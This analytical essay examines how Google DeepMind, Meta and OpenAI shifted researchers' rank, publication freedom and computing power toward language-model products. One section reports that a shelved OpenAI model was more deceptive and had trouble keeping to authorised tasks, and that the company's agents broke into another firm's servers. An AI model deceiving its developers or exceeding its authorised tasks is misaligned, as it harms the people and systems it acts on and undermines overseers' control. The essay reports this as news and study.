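In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team and had reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year. DeepMind confirmed the moves. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that some joined projects built around Gemini and others went to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs. Almost a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company.

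That is much lower than the 13 out of 29 that Zeki Data counted, but the two figures cover different groups. The newspaper counted only full-time DeepMind staff who had worked on any of several AlphaFold papers, while Zeki looked at the AlphaFold 2 paper alone. One count may also have treated a move to Isomorphic as leaving DeepMind, and the other as staying within the company.

Scientists outside DeepMind were mostly unconcerned. John Moult, who co-founded CASP and had said in 2020 that AlphaFold "largely solved" the prediction problem, told Scientific American that the team's end was not surprising. DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and passed it. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group's earlier methods helped make AlphaFold possible, said she would have done the same. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" she asked. Other groups were already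 extending the work, and the database and website stayed open.

Moult also pointed out that much remains unsolved. Many proteins change shape as they work, and researchers struggle to predict those changes or how other molecules will attach to them. DeepMind could have kept the team together to work on these problems, but it seems to have changed its approach to science instead. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science research, said that for nine years the strategy had been to give each project a concrete "grand challenge", but that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind was now also building general systems, based on Gemini, to help scientists and eventually do some of their work.

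The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* sets out the less generous interpretation, that a laboratory known for deep science was reorganising itself around the same race as everyone else. The strongest evidence is that Jumper and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, joined a Google group called Code Strike earlier in 2026. Its purpose was to make Gemini better at programming, where Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Finishing AlphaFold doesn't explain why a Nobel laureate in chemistry would spend the following months on a coding assistant, though he might have volunteered. He announced his move to Anthropic in June, and Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, followed him.

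Knowing when people moved would help distinguish the two interpretations. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. Moves made soon after the release of AlphaFold 3's code in late 2024 would look like the ordinary end of a project. Moves made in 2026, when Google was short of good programmers to work on coding models, would look more like displacement. Both probably happened, since fusion and enzyme design are not commercially urgent. DeepMind could largely settle the question by publishing how many people went to each project and when.

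### Hassabis steps back

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. Nolan (2026) writes in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president and reports to Pichai. Jeff Dean's departure became public the same day, though Google said the two moves were unconnected.

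Hassabis told staff that he wanted time to focus on the big picture, and he planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that some employees thought the change lowered the laboratory's status because its head was no longer a chief executive. Three engineers who spoke to Nolan saw power moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and another said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

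Google denied that power was shifting to California. It said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy" under Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu's background partly supports this denial, since he already held a senior post at DeepMind and hadn't come from one of Google's product divisions. But he was also Alphabet's chief AI architect, and he had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent model releases.

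The phrase "research autonomy" is vague. A laboratory may choose its own research questions but still need permission to publish the answers, or it may be free to study something but lack the processors to do it. Google could therefore keep its promise without shortening the embargo. The anonymous engineers spoke within days of the announcement, so they were describing what they expected and couldn't yet know how Kavukcuoglu would treat research that didn't contribute to Gemini.

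### Whether openness cost Google its lead

Google's restrictions on publishing rest on the idea that it gave away its lead by publishing its research. Many people who worked there thought it lost its lead because it was too cautious to release what it already had.

Shazeer and another Google engineer, Daniel De Freitas, had developed a chatbot years before ChatGPT. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that earlier controversies had made executives wary of public demonstrations. They worried about Google's reputation and about search advertising, which supplied most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. DeepMind had its own chatbot, Sparrow. In January 2023 Hassabis was still considering a private trial later that year, because DeepMind first wanted Sparrow to be able to cite its sources.

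The dates support this explanation. Google published the transformer paper in June 2017, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT more than five years later. If a six-month embargo had delayed the paper and every step that followed from it, ChatGPT would have appeared in about May 2023. Google had known about the transformer longer than anyone and employed people who wanted to build a chatbot with it, so another six months would probably have made little difference. Keeping the design secret for five years would have made a large difference, but Google would have had to stop its researchers from leaving with it, and other groups might have developed something similar.

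The desire to publish may also have harmed Google by discouraging researchers from joining large projects. *Google*, a newsletter article by 94040, quotes a former DeepMind researcher on this. According to the researcher, academics benefit most from being the first or last author of a paper, so only two people on each paper get much credit. DeepMind's recruits therefore tended to form groups of two or three and work on speculative ideas. A large language model needs many more people, most of whom will appear in the middle of a long list of authors. This is one person's opinion, but it points to a problem with rewarding papers that has nothing to do with rivals reading them. An embargo wouldn't fix that problem, but a promotion system that rewarded large joint projects might.

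The separation of Brain from DeepMind also looks like a handicap in hindsight, and Google's results improved for a time after it combined them. In late 2025 Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals, and OpenAI declared an internal emergency. By the summer of 2026 Google had fallen behind again, and Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates. The embargo predated both the recovery and the setback. Stricter publication review could not have corrected the problem that three engineers described to Nolan. They blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding, and one said that in 2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals moved ahead on models that write software.

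## Reports from Meta and OpenAI on rank, review and computing power

Google's researchers complained mainly about papers that managers delayed or refused. Researchers at Meta and OpenAI also describe losing seniority, computing power and whole teams. Most of these accounts are anonymous too, but some people central to the disputes have given their own versions.

### Facebook's open laboratory

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, founded the laboratory FAIR (now short for Fundamental AI Research) in December 2013. Its mission was to advance AI "through open research for the benefit of all". Facebook sold advertising, so a rival couldn't take much of its business by reading a FAIR paper on image recognition. FAIR's inventions also helped the company tag people in photographs and find hate speech.

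Goldman (2025) interviewed seven former Meta employees, several of them from FAIR, for *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*. One who left in 2021 remembered that "you could pitch a project to your manager and just do it", whether in robotics, vision or speech.

In 2022 Meta moved FAIR into Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, and many researchers left. The laboratory recovered its standing in 2023 with Llama, a language model whose weights outsiders could download. But the Llama researchers had fought for computing power with another Meta research team, which was building a rival model that Meta later abandoned. More than half of the Llama paper's 14 authors left the company within six months of publishing it. No product team seems to have been involved in the fight over computing power.

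Soon afterwards, Meta set up an organisation called GenAI to build generative AI products, and gave it responsibility for Llama after the second version. In January 2024 Meta merged FAIR and GenAI, which one former FAIR leader called a "blow". Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent against Google*, presented the merger as a way to compete for researchers. Both descriptions could be right, since the merger probably helped people who wanted to build large language models and did little for those working on anything else.

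Former staff told Goldman that FAIR also received less computing power than the generative AI teams. Meta said it doesn't comment on how it allocates computing power.

In April 2025 Joelle Pineau, who had directed FAIR since 2023, announced that she was leaving. She wrote that it was "time to create space for others to pursue the work", according to Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025). Some former colleagues saw her departure as the end of the laboratory, but Pineau told Goldman that Meta still strongly supported exploratory research.

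LeCun called it "a new beginning" and argued that FAIR could return to long-term work with GenAI responsible for products. A separate product group can protect researchers because managers can turn to that group when a product breaks. But this protection depends on the research group keeping its staff and processors, and the former employees said that Meta had been shifting resources to GenAI.

Not everyone who had worked at Meta regretted the change. William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019, said researchers had worked much like professors, with more computing power and better pay, and called this a "honeymoon period". Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer whose team the company had laid off, thought companies that want fundamental research should give universities money without conditions and keep their own laboratories close to products. His proposal is close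 to the division of labour that follows from Aghion and colleagues' model, with freedom early in a line of research and direction late. This arrangement works less well for research that needs tens of thousands of processors, which few universities have.

### A new boss and another reviewer

GenAI released Llama 4 that April, and it was a disappointment. LeCun later said that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different versions of the model for different tests, and that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. GenAI, the product group that had displaced FAIR, therefore lost its position within about a year and a half.

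In June 2025 Zuckerberg invested more than $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models, and hired its 28-year-old co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's first chief AI officer. According to a memo obtained by Fortune (2025), the product teams, FAIR and a new laboratory would all belong to a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, as the division's chief scientist. LeCun remained chief scientist of FAIR and now reported to Wang, a person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2025).

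Zuckerberg said he was formalising a role that Zhao already had, now that recruitment was going well. Sherwood News' *Tension emerges between Meta's AI teams* relays a different explanation from The Information, which is that Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI, had even signed its employment paperwork, and was given the title to persuade him to stay. If so, LeCun lost standing because Meta wanted to keep Zhao from leaving for a competitor, possibly without anyone at Meta deciding that FAIR mattered less.

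Rank matters to researchers because it determines who settles their disputes. In August Wang split the division into four groups. One, TBD Lab (for "to be determined"), would build the large language models, and Wang would lead it. FAIR would develop ideas that could later help to train larger models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*. The other two groups would handle product-focused research and infrastructure. If FAIR and TBD Lab wanted the same processors, Wang, the head of TBD Lab, would decide.

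Within weeks, Meta added another layer of review for FAIR's publications. The Information learned of it from two people, and six said that some FAIR staff saw it as a new limit on their freedom to share work. Meta had also been pressing FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time on outside publication, which can help competitors. The added review bothered LeCun so much that in September he wondered aloud to colleagues whether he should resign as FAIR's chief scientist.

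Two sources are reasonable evidence that the rule existed, but not of how many papers it stopped. The pressure to help with products may have reduced publication more than the rule did. If a researcher who used to write two papers a year now spends half the week on products, they publish one fewer even if the new reviewer approves everything. An extra reviewer who independently approves nine papers in ten would block only a tenth of the remaining papers.

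The August reorganisation involved no layoffs, according to a person quoted in Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*. Two months later, Meta planned to cut about 600 AI jobs. Roth reported in *Meta is axing 600 roles across its AI division* that the cuts affected FAIR, product and infrastructure staff, but that Meta kept hiring for its superintelligence team.

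### LeCun's two disagreements

LeCun left in November 2025 and started his own company. Futurism said he left because he had to report to Wang and saw FAIR "hollowed out by firings". LeCun gave his own reasons in a Financial Times interview, which The Decoder summarised in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said that Wang learned quickly but had no experience of research or of what attracts and repels researchers. He also complained that product teams had ignored FAIR's best ideas in favour of safe, proven ones, and that staying had become "politically difficult".

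His main scientific objection was that large language models are a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence. He wanted to build systems that use video and other data to learn how the physical world behaves, and then plan with that knowledge. He said Meta's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled", meaning wholly convinced that large language models were the right approach.

A company can overrule a scientist on a question like this and still let the scientist publish everything, or it can adopt the scientist's theory and forbid publication because it expects the work to be valuable. If Zuckerberg had agreed with LeCun, Meta would have had more reason to keep his papers secret. Because Meta was betting on language models instead, it had little competitive advantage to lose by publishing papers on the alternative, so protecting a lead was a poor reason to review those papers more strictly.

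The two disputes did overlap in one respect. LeCun suspected that many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, wanted him to stop saying publicly that language models were a dead end. That concerned his public remarks more than his papers, and Meta's discomfort is understandable, since it was spending tens of billions of dollars on AI and its plans depended on such models. Progress since then has made its choice easier to defend. By October 2026, OpenAI's model was solving hundreds of research problems in mathematics, although such results can't show whether the same approach will lead to superintelligence.

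The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* attributes LeCun's thoughts of resigning partly to Zhao's appointment. Publication review therefore probably contributed to his departure, but he had at least three other grievances that faster approval of his papers would not have resolved.

### A secret laboratory and the product executives

Meta's TBD Lab is a secretive research organisation whose staff build models and leave most of the selling to others, so it doesn't fit the usual picture of a product team taking over from researchers. About 100 handpicked people work there, in a part of Meta's headquarters that requires a special badge. Wang and Zuckerberg have offices inside, and other employees have occasionally tried to sneak in, according to the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge*. Zuckerberg wanted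 to keep the group away from the company's bureaucracy, according to two people cited in *Meta’s new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* (Tan, 2025).

Meta's new AI team soon came into conflict with the product side. Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company*, which summarises the same New York Times report, says that Wang privately disagreed with Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, over whether the team should first catch up with OpenAI and Google or improve Meta's advertising and social media. According to Keegan and Molla, in *Reports*, the newspaper also reported that Meta had asked Bosworth to cut $2 billion from Reality Labs' budget. Meta disputed its account of the $2 billion.

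The argument was still going on in June 2026. People familiar with the discussions told the Financial Times that Wang gave priority to better models, while some other leaders worried more about launching AI products quickly. Wang seems to have won much of what researchers usually ask for, including money, computing power and some distance from product deadlines. He didn't ask for openness, and several people said he wanted Meta to rely more on proprietary models.

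Secrecy also led to a dispute over credit. TBD Lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, and Wang suggested that the lab had developed it "from scratch". The model used some code and data from Llama 4, and his remark annoyed people who thought he had slighted the Llama team. A detailed paper with a list of authors would have recorded who did what. Without one, staff depend on an executive's public remarks for credit. Meta told the Financial Times that "Alex's record speaks for itself", citing the team he had built and the model's launch. This reply defended Wang's ability but did not address the complaint about Llama.

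Muse Spark was proprietary, a clear break from Llama, but Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include open models (Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026)). Meta had launched a family of open-source models by September, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026). Releasing open models did not necessarily make FAIR's publication review any easier.

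FAIR still exists, though former employees thought it was dying and LeCun left seven months after promising a new beginning. Rob Fergus leads its longer-term research, and the laboratory is still associated with tools the public can try, such as Segment Anything, which picks out objects in images and video (AI Engineer's *FAIR, Meta*).

Meta's other research appointments in 2026 emphasized practical work. In June its superintelligence division hired three founders of Virtue AI, an AI security start-up (Axios, *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, 2026). One of them, Dawn Song, became a vice president for AI research and said that AI agents must prove they can do useful work in the real world (Jungco, *Meta’s New AI Research Chief Says AI Agents Must Prove Real Value*, 2026). In October Meta parted ways with Virtue AI, and a spokesperson said the arrangement "didn't work out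 as planned" (Gold, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026).

### Computing credits at OpenAI

OpenAI had already stopped disclosing how it trained its main models by 2023, so its researchers had less freedom to publish to lose. In 2026, they complained about computing power. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report from February reprinted in the Irish Times, draws on accounts from ten current and former employees. Researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits" before starting a project, as they do at other large technology companies. People close to OpenAI said that over several months, researchers who didn't work on language models often received no credits, or too few to test their ideas.

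A grant that is too small can be as bad as a refusal. Suppose a team expects its new training method to raise a model's score on a test from 70 to 71, but scores typically vary by about a point when the same model is trained again. With two runs of the old method and two of the new, the standard error of the difference is also about one point, so the team can't distinguish a real gain from luck. It needs eight runs of each, 16 in total, to halve the error and make a one-point gain fairly convincing. If the executives grant it only four runs, it will use up its credits without learning whether the idea works, and it will have nothing persuasive to put in its next application.

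Executives know that some ideas improve small models but not large ones, so they can reasonably ask a research team for evidence from a larger model. But the team can't produce that evidence without the processors it is applying for.

The same arithmetic gives executives a good reason to concentrate their resources. With 64 runs, they can fund four such teams properly, but splitting the runs among sixteen teams would leave each with too few to be useful. OpenAI was also under pressure from Google's Gemini 3, and in December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. One former employee described the competition as a "crazy, cut-throat race" in which companies spend so much that they have to focus on what they already know how to do.

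Jenny Xiao, an investor who used to do research at OpenAI, thought observers worried too much about who had the best model. In her view, OpenAI's main advantage is the hundreds of millions of people who habitually use ChatGPT. If she is right, exploratory research is worth less to the company than it was, because customers will stay even when a rival's model is somewhat better. But ChatGPT began as a research preview in 2022, so OpenAI might never have acquired those customers if it had funded only its existing products.

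Control over computing power restricts some researchers more than control over their papers does. An author whose paper OpenAI refused could rebuild the method at a rival, but leaving doesn't help a researcher whose idea needs a large cluster of processors. A start-up may be keen to support an untested idea, but according to Fortune (2026), new AI companies don't have access to vast computing clusters, while established ones complain that they lack the capacity for exploratory research.

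### Mark Chen's reply

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the employees' description. He told the Financial Times that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment" and includes hundreds of projects proposed by researchers themselves.

Chen and the employees could both be telling the truth. If OpenAI used 40 per cent of its computing power to serve customers, 55 per cent to study and train language models and 5 per cent on everything else, then 60 per cent would go to research of some sort. But if 300 small projects shared the last 5 per cent, each would have about one six-thousandth of the total. The dispute depends partly on how OpenAI classifies its largest training runs. Training the model behind the next ChatGPT is long-term research if it teaches the company something fundamental, but product development if the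 main purpose is to have something to release.

OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing how it divides its computing power among serving customers, training models for release, experiments on language models and other experiments. It would also need to publish the totals. If the share for other experiments fell from 10 to 5 per cent while the company's computing power tripled, the researchers running them would still have 50 per cent more computing power than before.

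OpenAI could test the employees' complaint more directly by reporting, for each field, how many researchers applied for credits, how much they asked for and how much they received, before and after the code red. A video team that asks for 1,000 units and gets 900 has little to complain about. If it gets 100 but needs at least 400, it can't test its idea, despite the majority Chen cites.

### Tworek and Pachocki

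The best-documented refusal concerns Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research at OpenAI. He joined in 2019 and led the company's work on reasoning models, which, like DeepSeek's R1, work through problems in steps. He left in January 2026 to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, which would let a model keep acquiring knowledge without losing what it had already learned. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. If a user gives it a new medical guideline, it can use the guideline in that conversation but won't retain it afterwards. Developers can train the model again on the new material, but this can damage its knowledge of other subjects. People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more staff and computing power, and that this ended in a stand-off with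 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist.

Reports suggest that Tworek lost an argument with a fellow researcher, Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising. The company sided with its chief scientist over the direction of research, according to a Wired headline quoted in Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*.

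Tworek put more blame on commercial priorities. In a podcast interview summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he said he wanted to do the kind of risky research that is no longer possible at a company that has to put measures such as user growth first. He also said that teams work in silos and that high pay makes researchers reluctant to risk their jobs on work that may fail. He thought the other leading companies had the same faults.

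Commercial pressure and scientific doubt can combine to stop a project, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that solving continual learning would be worth $20 billion to OpenAI, and that Tworek gives his approach a 10 per cent chance of success while Pachocki gives it 2 per cent. Tworek would then value the attempt at $2 billion and Pachocki would value it at $400 million. If the necessary processors could instead earn $1 billion by improving ChatGPT, Pachocki would refuse and Tworek would be furious. If ChatGPT needed the processors less and they could earn only $300 million there, Pachocki would approve the project despite his doubts. The refusal would therefore depend on both the scientists' disagreement and ChatGPT's need for processors.

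The real reason would be clearer if OpenAI disclosed how it used the processors instead. If Pachocki gave them to another team with a different approach to continual learning, the dispute was mainly scientific. If OpenAI used them to make ChatGPT faster, the dispute was closer to a conflict between research and product, and if it used them for a larger language model, the dispute was some of each.

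OpenAI's researchers had fought over computing power before. In 2024 Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, wrote that he and Barret Zoph, then a vice president of research, had had "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1". Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) quote the remark in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, but it isn't clear from the remark which side either man took. Tworek had worked on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, so his earlier project had come through a similar dispute and become an important product. That may have given him confidence in his judgement about continual learning, but it doesn't show he was right, since outsiders don't remember the contested projects that failed.

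### The end of the side projects

People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the teams behind Sora, which generated video, and DALL-E, which generated images, felt neglected because executives thought their work less relevant to ChatGPT. OpenAI decided to close the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and the Sora service for outside developers in September. In April it also absorbed OpenAI for Science, a research team, into its other groups. According to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*, the company's leaders called such projects "side quests".

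Sora's closure is weak evidence that OpenAI had turned against research, because Sora was a consumer product and was losing a lot of money. It cost about $1 million a day to run, and its users had fallen from a peak of around a million to fewer than 500,000, so running it cost more than $60 per user per month. A company with no interest in ChatGPT would probably have closed it too. Bill Peebles, who led the team, praised Sora for prompting "a huge amount of investment in video across the industry", but other companies' investment didn't cover OpenAI's costs.

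OpenAI for Science is the more relevant case, because it was a research group. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, one day before it announced the departure of the group's leader, Kevin Weil. The company said it was decentralising the team. The Next Web called that a euphemism for dismantling it, and Weil's independent unit did disappear. But OpenAI continued to do scientific research, and six months later it released its hundreds of mathematical results, which had needed little computing power on average. Scientific work seems to have continued where a general language model could do it without much computation.

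Peebles, Weil and a third executive, Srinivas Narayanan, announced on the same Friday that they were leaving. Narayanan had helped build OpenAI's products and said he wanted to spend time with his family, so only two of the three departures are obviously connected to the closures.

### The Superalignment team's fifth

Safety researchers don't belong wholly to either the research side or the product side. Like other researchers, they need computing power for work that may not benefit the company for years. But they also test models before release, and a bad result can delay a launch that both the product team and the researchers who trained the model are eager for.

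In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team a fifth of its computing power. According to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew, the team received only 1 or 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI's promise covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023. The team was to get a fifth of that, to be used over four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, the team was due 20, or five a year. Once the company was using 300 units a year, five would have been less than 2 per cent of the total, and OpenAI could have said that it was on schedule. But if the New Yorker's figure refers to the amount secured in 2023, the company fell far short. In either case the team lasted only ten months, so it can't have received what OpenAI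 had promised it over four years.

Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had for some time disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sutskever had announced his departure a few days earlier, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. OpenAI dissolved their team and moved its work into other research groups.

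Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI wanted to announce its GPT-4o model that same month, on 13 May, the day before a Google event. The safety staff had nine days for their assessment, and one source said they worked more than 20 hours a day. They asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date couldn't move. That September, many of her teams thought o1 was unfit for release, but Altman overruled them.

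OpenAI disputes this history. It says it followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process" for GPT-4o and bases release dates only on its own readiness checks. Two members of its board's safety committee said the company had delivered o1 safely. Some employees were glad to see cautious colleagues leave, considering them too academic and too reluctant to release anything.

### The model OpenAI shelved

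Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

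This is a change from 2024, when objections failed to delay a launch by even a few days. OpenAI lost time while it was competing hard with Anthropic for business customers. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The delay was fairly short, however, since a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that November.

Commercial interests may also have favoured stopping GPT-6.1. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers in July, and few businesses would pay for an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A sensible product manager might have stopped the model without caring about safety more broadly. It would be more impressive if OpenAI held back a model that customers loved and only its alignment testers distrusted.

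A company can let its testers stop a launch and still not give safety researchers the resources they want, such as enough processors to find out why a model deceives people. Weeks before OpenAI shelved the model, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led a team on the company's mission, were leaving. Sandhini Agarwal, another former leader of safety teams, had left in July. Wired described the reorganisation of the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models as messy.

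### Which levers the two companies used

Meta and OpenAI both moved resources towards large language models, but their researchers experienced the change differently.

| Lever | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | LeCun had to report to Wang, who also led TBD Lab | Leaders backed Pachocki over Tworek |
| Publication review | Extra review for FAIR in 2025 | Few methods of its main models published since 2023 |
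| Computing power | Former staff say FAIR received less; Meta won't comment | Executives approve credits, and researchers outside language models report refusals |
| Cuts and closures | About 600 AI jobs, some at FAIR | Sora closed, OpenAI for Science absorbed |

Meta relied more visibly on rank and review because it had founded FAIR on a promise of openness. To make the laboratory serve the company's models, Meta had to change whom the scientists answered to and what they could release, which visibly reduced their freedom. OpenAI had made no comparable promise about Sora or continual learning. Its executives could change the direction of research by declining the next application for computing credits, without making a new rule.

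A manager can defend refusing a researcher computing power more easily than refusing to let them publish. A finished paper costs little money to release, and the researcher knows this. Processors are scarce, so giving them to one team leaves fewer for another, and a researcher who is refused them can't easily tell whether the manager disliked the idea or needed the machines elsewhere.

The consequences at OpenAI would also take longer to reverse than those at Meta. If Meta abolished its extra review, FAIR could release any papers held up there within weeks, though some would be out of date. If OpenAI decided that Tworek had been right about continual learning, it would have no unpublished paper to release and would have to find the processors, run the experiments and probably hire someone else to lead them.

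## Reports of unwelcome findings held back

Executives who refuse a team processors, or delay its paper on a training method, are usually trying to keep their company ahead of rivals. AI companies are also accused of withholding research to protect a product's reputation. Such research would give rivals little to copy, but it describes harm that the product does or shows that the product is worse than customers think.

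The difference matters to people outside the company. If the company with the compressed chatbot delays the paper on its compression method by six months, its own customers lose nothing, and its rivals' customers wait longer for cheaper answers. If it also delays the finding about private text by six months, and the chatbot reveals the details of 200 people a month, 1,200 people lose their privacy before anyone outside the company can object.

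Rivals are also less likely to expose this kind of secret, because often only the company has the usage records that would reveal the problem. The finding can stay embarrassing for years.

### Google and the language-model paper

The best-known case is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper that Google's managers ordered Timnit Gebru to withdraw in November 2020. She had written it with four Google colleagues and a University of Washington researcher, according to Fortune (2020). A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings likely words together without understanding them. The paper considered whether language models could be too big, and raised concerns about the energy that training uses and the prejudices that models absorb from their training text. It called any method that relies on datasets too large to document "inherently risky", in a passage that VentureBeat quoted.

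Jeff Dean's email, published in Platformer, gave two examples of research he thought the paper had ignored. The paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but not later work that made models much more efficient, and it discussed bias but not recent ways to reduce it. Both criticisms may be fair, but addressing them would also have made Google's technology look better, so a reviewer could have asked for the same changes either to improve the scholarship or to protect the company's image.

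Missing references are usually easy to add. Gebru wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment and was planning revisions when her manager's manager told her to retract it by the following week. She asked what she could change. Google eventually let her manager read her the criticism from a confidential document. Only Google has the records that would show whether its reviewers had ever stopped a favourable paper because it left out unfavourable research.

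The two sides also disagree about how Gebru left. Dean wrote that she had threatened to resign unless Google met several conditions, including telling her whom he had consulted, and that Google accepted her resignation. In her version, reported by Data Center Dynamics, she refused to retract the paper without further discussion and said she would leave after an appropriate period if Google didn't agree to that. Google cut off her access immediately. Even in Dean's account she had offered to work out a leaving date, so Google seems to have chosen the timing. Google also objected to an email she had sent to colleagues about its treatment of women and minorities, so the paper wasn't the only dispute.

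A staff letter accused Google of "unprecedented research censorship", and 1,600 employees had signed it within days, according to VentureBeat. The signatures show how strongly staff felt, though few signers can have known what the reviewers wrote. The case is unusually well documented because both Gebru's and Dean's own words became public, but the review itself remains hidden.

### Sensitive topics and a positive tone

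Three employees told Dave and Dastin that Google's "sensitive topics" review had begun in June 2020, several months before the dispute over Gebru's paper. An internal page warned research staff that "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a reprint of the same Reuters report, gives more of the list. Some topics, such as religion, Iran and COVID-19, could cause trouble for almost any company if a paper handled them carelessly. Others included self-driving vehicles, home security, location data and content recommendation systems. Google or a sister company had products in all four of these fields, so a Google scientist working in them might well be studying those products.

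That summer a senior manager reviewed a paper on recommendation systems, which services such as YouTube use to choose what people see next. Shortly before publication, the manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. According to Reuters, quoted in Hasnain's *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, the draft raised concerns that the technology could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version instead described how such systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diverse content.

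This case is clearer than Gebru's because the instruction concerned tone and nobody seems to have claimed that the draft was wrong. The evidence is also fairly strong. Reuters had internal web pages, correspondence that a source read aloud to its reporters, and interviews with eight current and former employees, but it identified only a few affected papers. Google declined to comment.

### A flaw in a rival's product

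The Financial Times report on DeepMind's embargo in 2025 also described two papers that the laboratory had allegedly blocked. According to Berkowitz's summary, one compared Gemini's abilities unfavourably with those of OpenAI's GPT-4, and the other revealed weaknesses in ChatGPT.

The first decision is easy to explain, but the second is harder, because bad news about ChatGPT should have been good for Google. According to ITdaily, DeepMind wanted to avoid seeming "hostile". It may have feared retaliation, since language models share many weaknesses and OpenAI's researchers could probably have replied with a paper about Gemini. If each company keeps quiet about the other's faults, both products look safer than they are, even without an agreement between the companies.

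According to Berkowitz's summary, DeepMind defended itself by saying that it follows a policy of responsible disclosure for security flaws. This means researchers tell a product's maker about a flaw, give it a fixed time to fix it, often 90 days, and then publish. DeepMind's researchers had done this with OpenAI before. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and others discovered that ChatGPT could reproduce text from its training data if a user asked it to repeat one word forever. They told OpenAI and published about three months later.

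Responsible disclosure can justify a delay of that kind but not a permanent refusal. The accounts of the blocked paper don't give its title, so outsiders can't tell whether it eventually came out. DeepMind could answer much of the criticism by saying whether it had told OpenAI about the weaknesses. If it neither told OpenAI nor published, ChatGPT's users got no benefit from the discovery.

### OpenAI's economists

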